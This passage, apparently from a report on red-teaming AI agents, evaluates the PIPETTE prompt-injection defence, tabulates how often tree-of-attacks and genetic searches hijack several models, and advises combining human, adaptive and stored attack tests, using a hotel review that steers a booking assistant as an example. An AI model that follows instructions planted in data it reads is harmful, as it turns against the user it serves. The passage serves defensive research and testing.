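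PIPETTE collected more working attacks than either of the other tools for both models. On Qwen3-4B it collected 8,299, and training on them gave the best result in every row of the table. A large collection is therefore not a problem in itself, and its size may even have helped.

### PIPETTE's defence and its remaining failures

Training on collected attacks can also make an agent less useful. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%.

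PIPETTE's second half tries to prevent this by training the agent to check whether the data it has just read contains instructions, and whether each action it plans serves the user's request. The training also gives separate feedback on each token, which helps distinguish the parts of a response that follow the attack from those that do the user's work. With this training, Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B completed 41.2%.

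Stored attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models in AgentDojo. The next table shows how three models did against the adaptive searches, again on the 40 selected tasks. The rival defences are training methods that other researchers developed.

| Model | Defence | Tree of attacks | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
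| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The improvement on gpt-oss-20b is far too large to be chance, but genetic search still hijacked four of the 40 tasks. On Qwen3.6-27B, the defence also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under the tree of attacks, from 97.5% to 87.5%.

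These rates are poor estimates of how often the agents would fail in general, because stored attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B on every selected task. He and colleagues therefore describe the tasks as a stress test. But the attackers were fairly weak. They used a small model to write the attacks, stopped after about 250 attempts, and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. A stronger attacker who studied the defence might do better. The researchers also ran only one round of attack and training, so they didn't look for weaknesses that the training might have introduced.

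### Combining the three kinds of test

Well before PIPETTE, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) observed that automated attackers struggled with variety, often repeating known strategies or producing new ones that didn't work. Human testers can contribute knowledge that the attacker's designers didn't think to include, such as regional politics or slang. People also have to decide whether an unexpected response breaks the developer's policy, because no stored rule covers it yet.

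Human competitions are particularly useful when models already resist the known attacks, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues about Dziemian and colleagues' competition. But human testing is slow and expensive, and its findings apply only to the versions tested. OpenAI therefore turns the results into automated tests that it can repeat on later models.

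The travel company could do the same. Suppose a human tester discovers that a hotel review can make the booking assistant choose the wrong hotel. An adaptive attacker could then look for other reviews that have the same effect, including ones that still work after the company's first fix. The company could add some of the successful attacks to a fixed set and run it after every update. If an update gave the assistant a new ability, such as making payments, the company would need new human and adaptive tests, because the stored attacks would not test whether that ability could be misused.

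The company should keep some of the stored attacks out of its training data and filters. Otherwise the set will soon measure only how well the assistant recognises attacks it has already seen. The company should also choose attacks that use different strategies. Ten attacks that work in different ways may reveal more than a thousand rewordings of one, and they cost less to run. A supplier that says it tested its agent against 7,000 successful attacks should also say how many strategies they represent and whether the attacker could adapt to the finished product.
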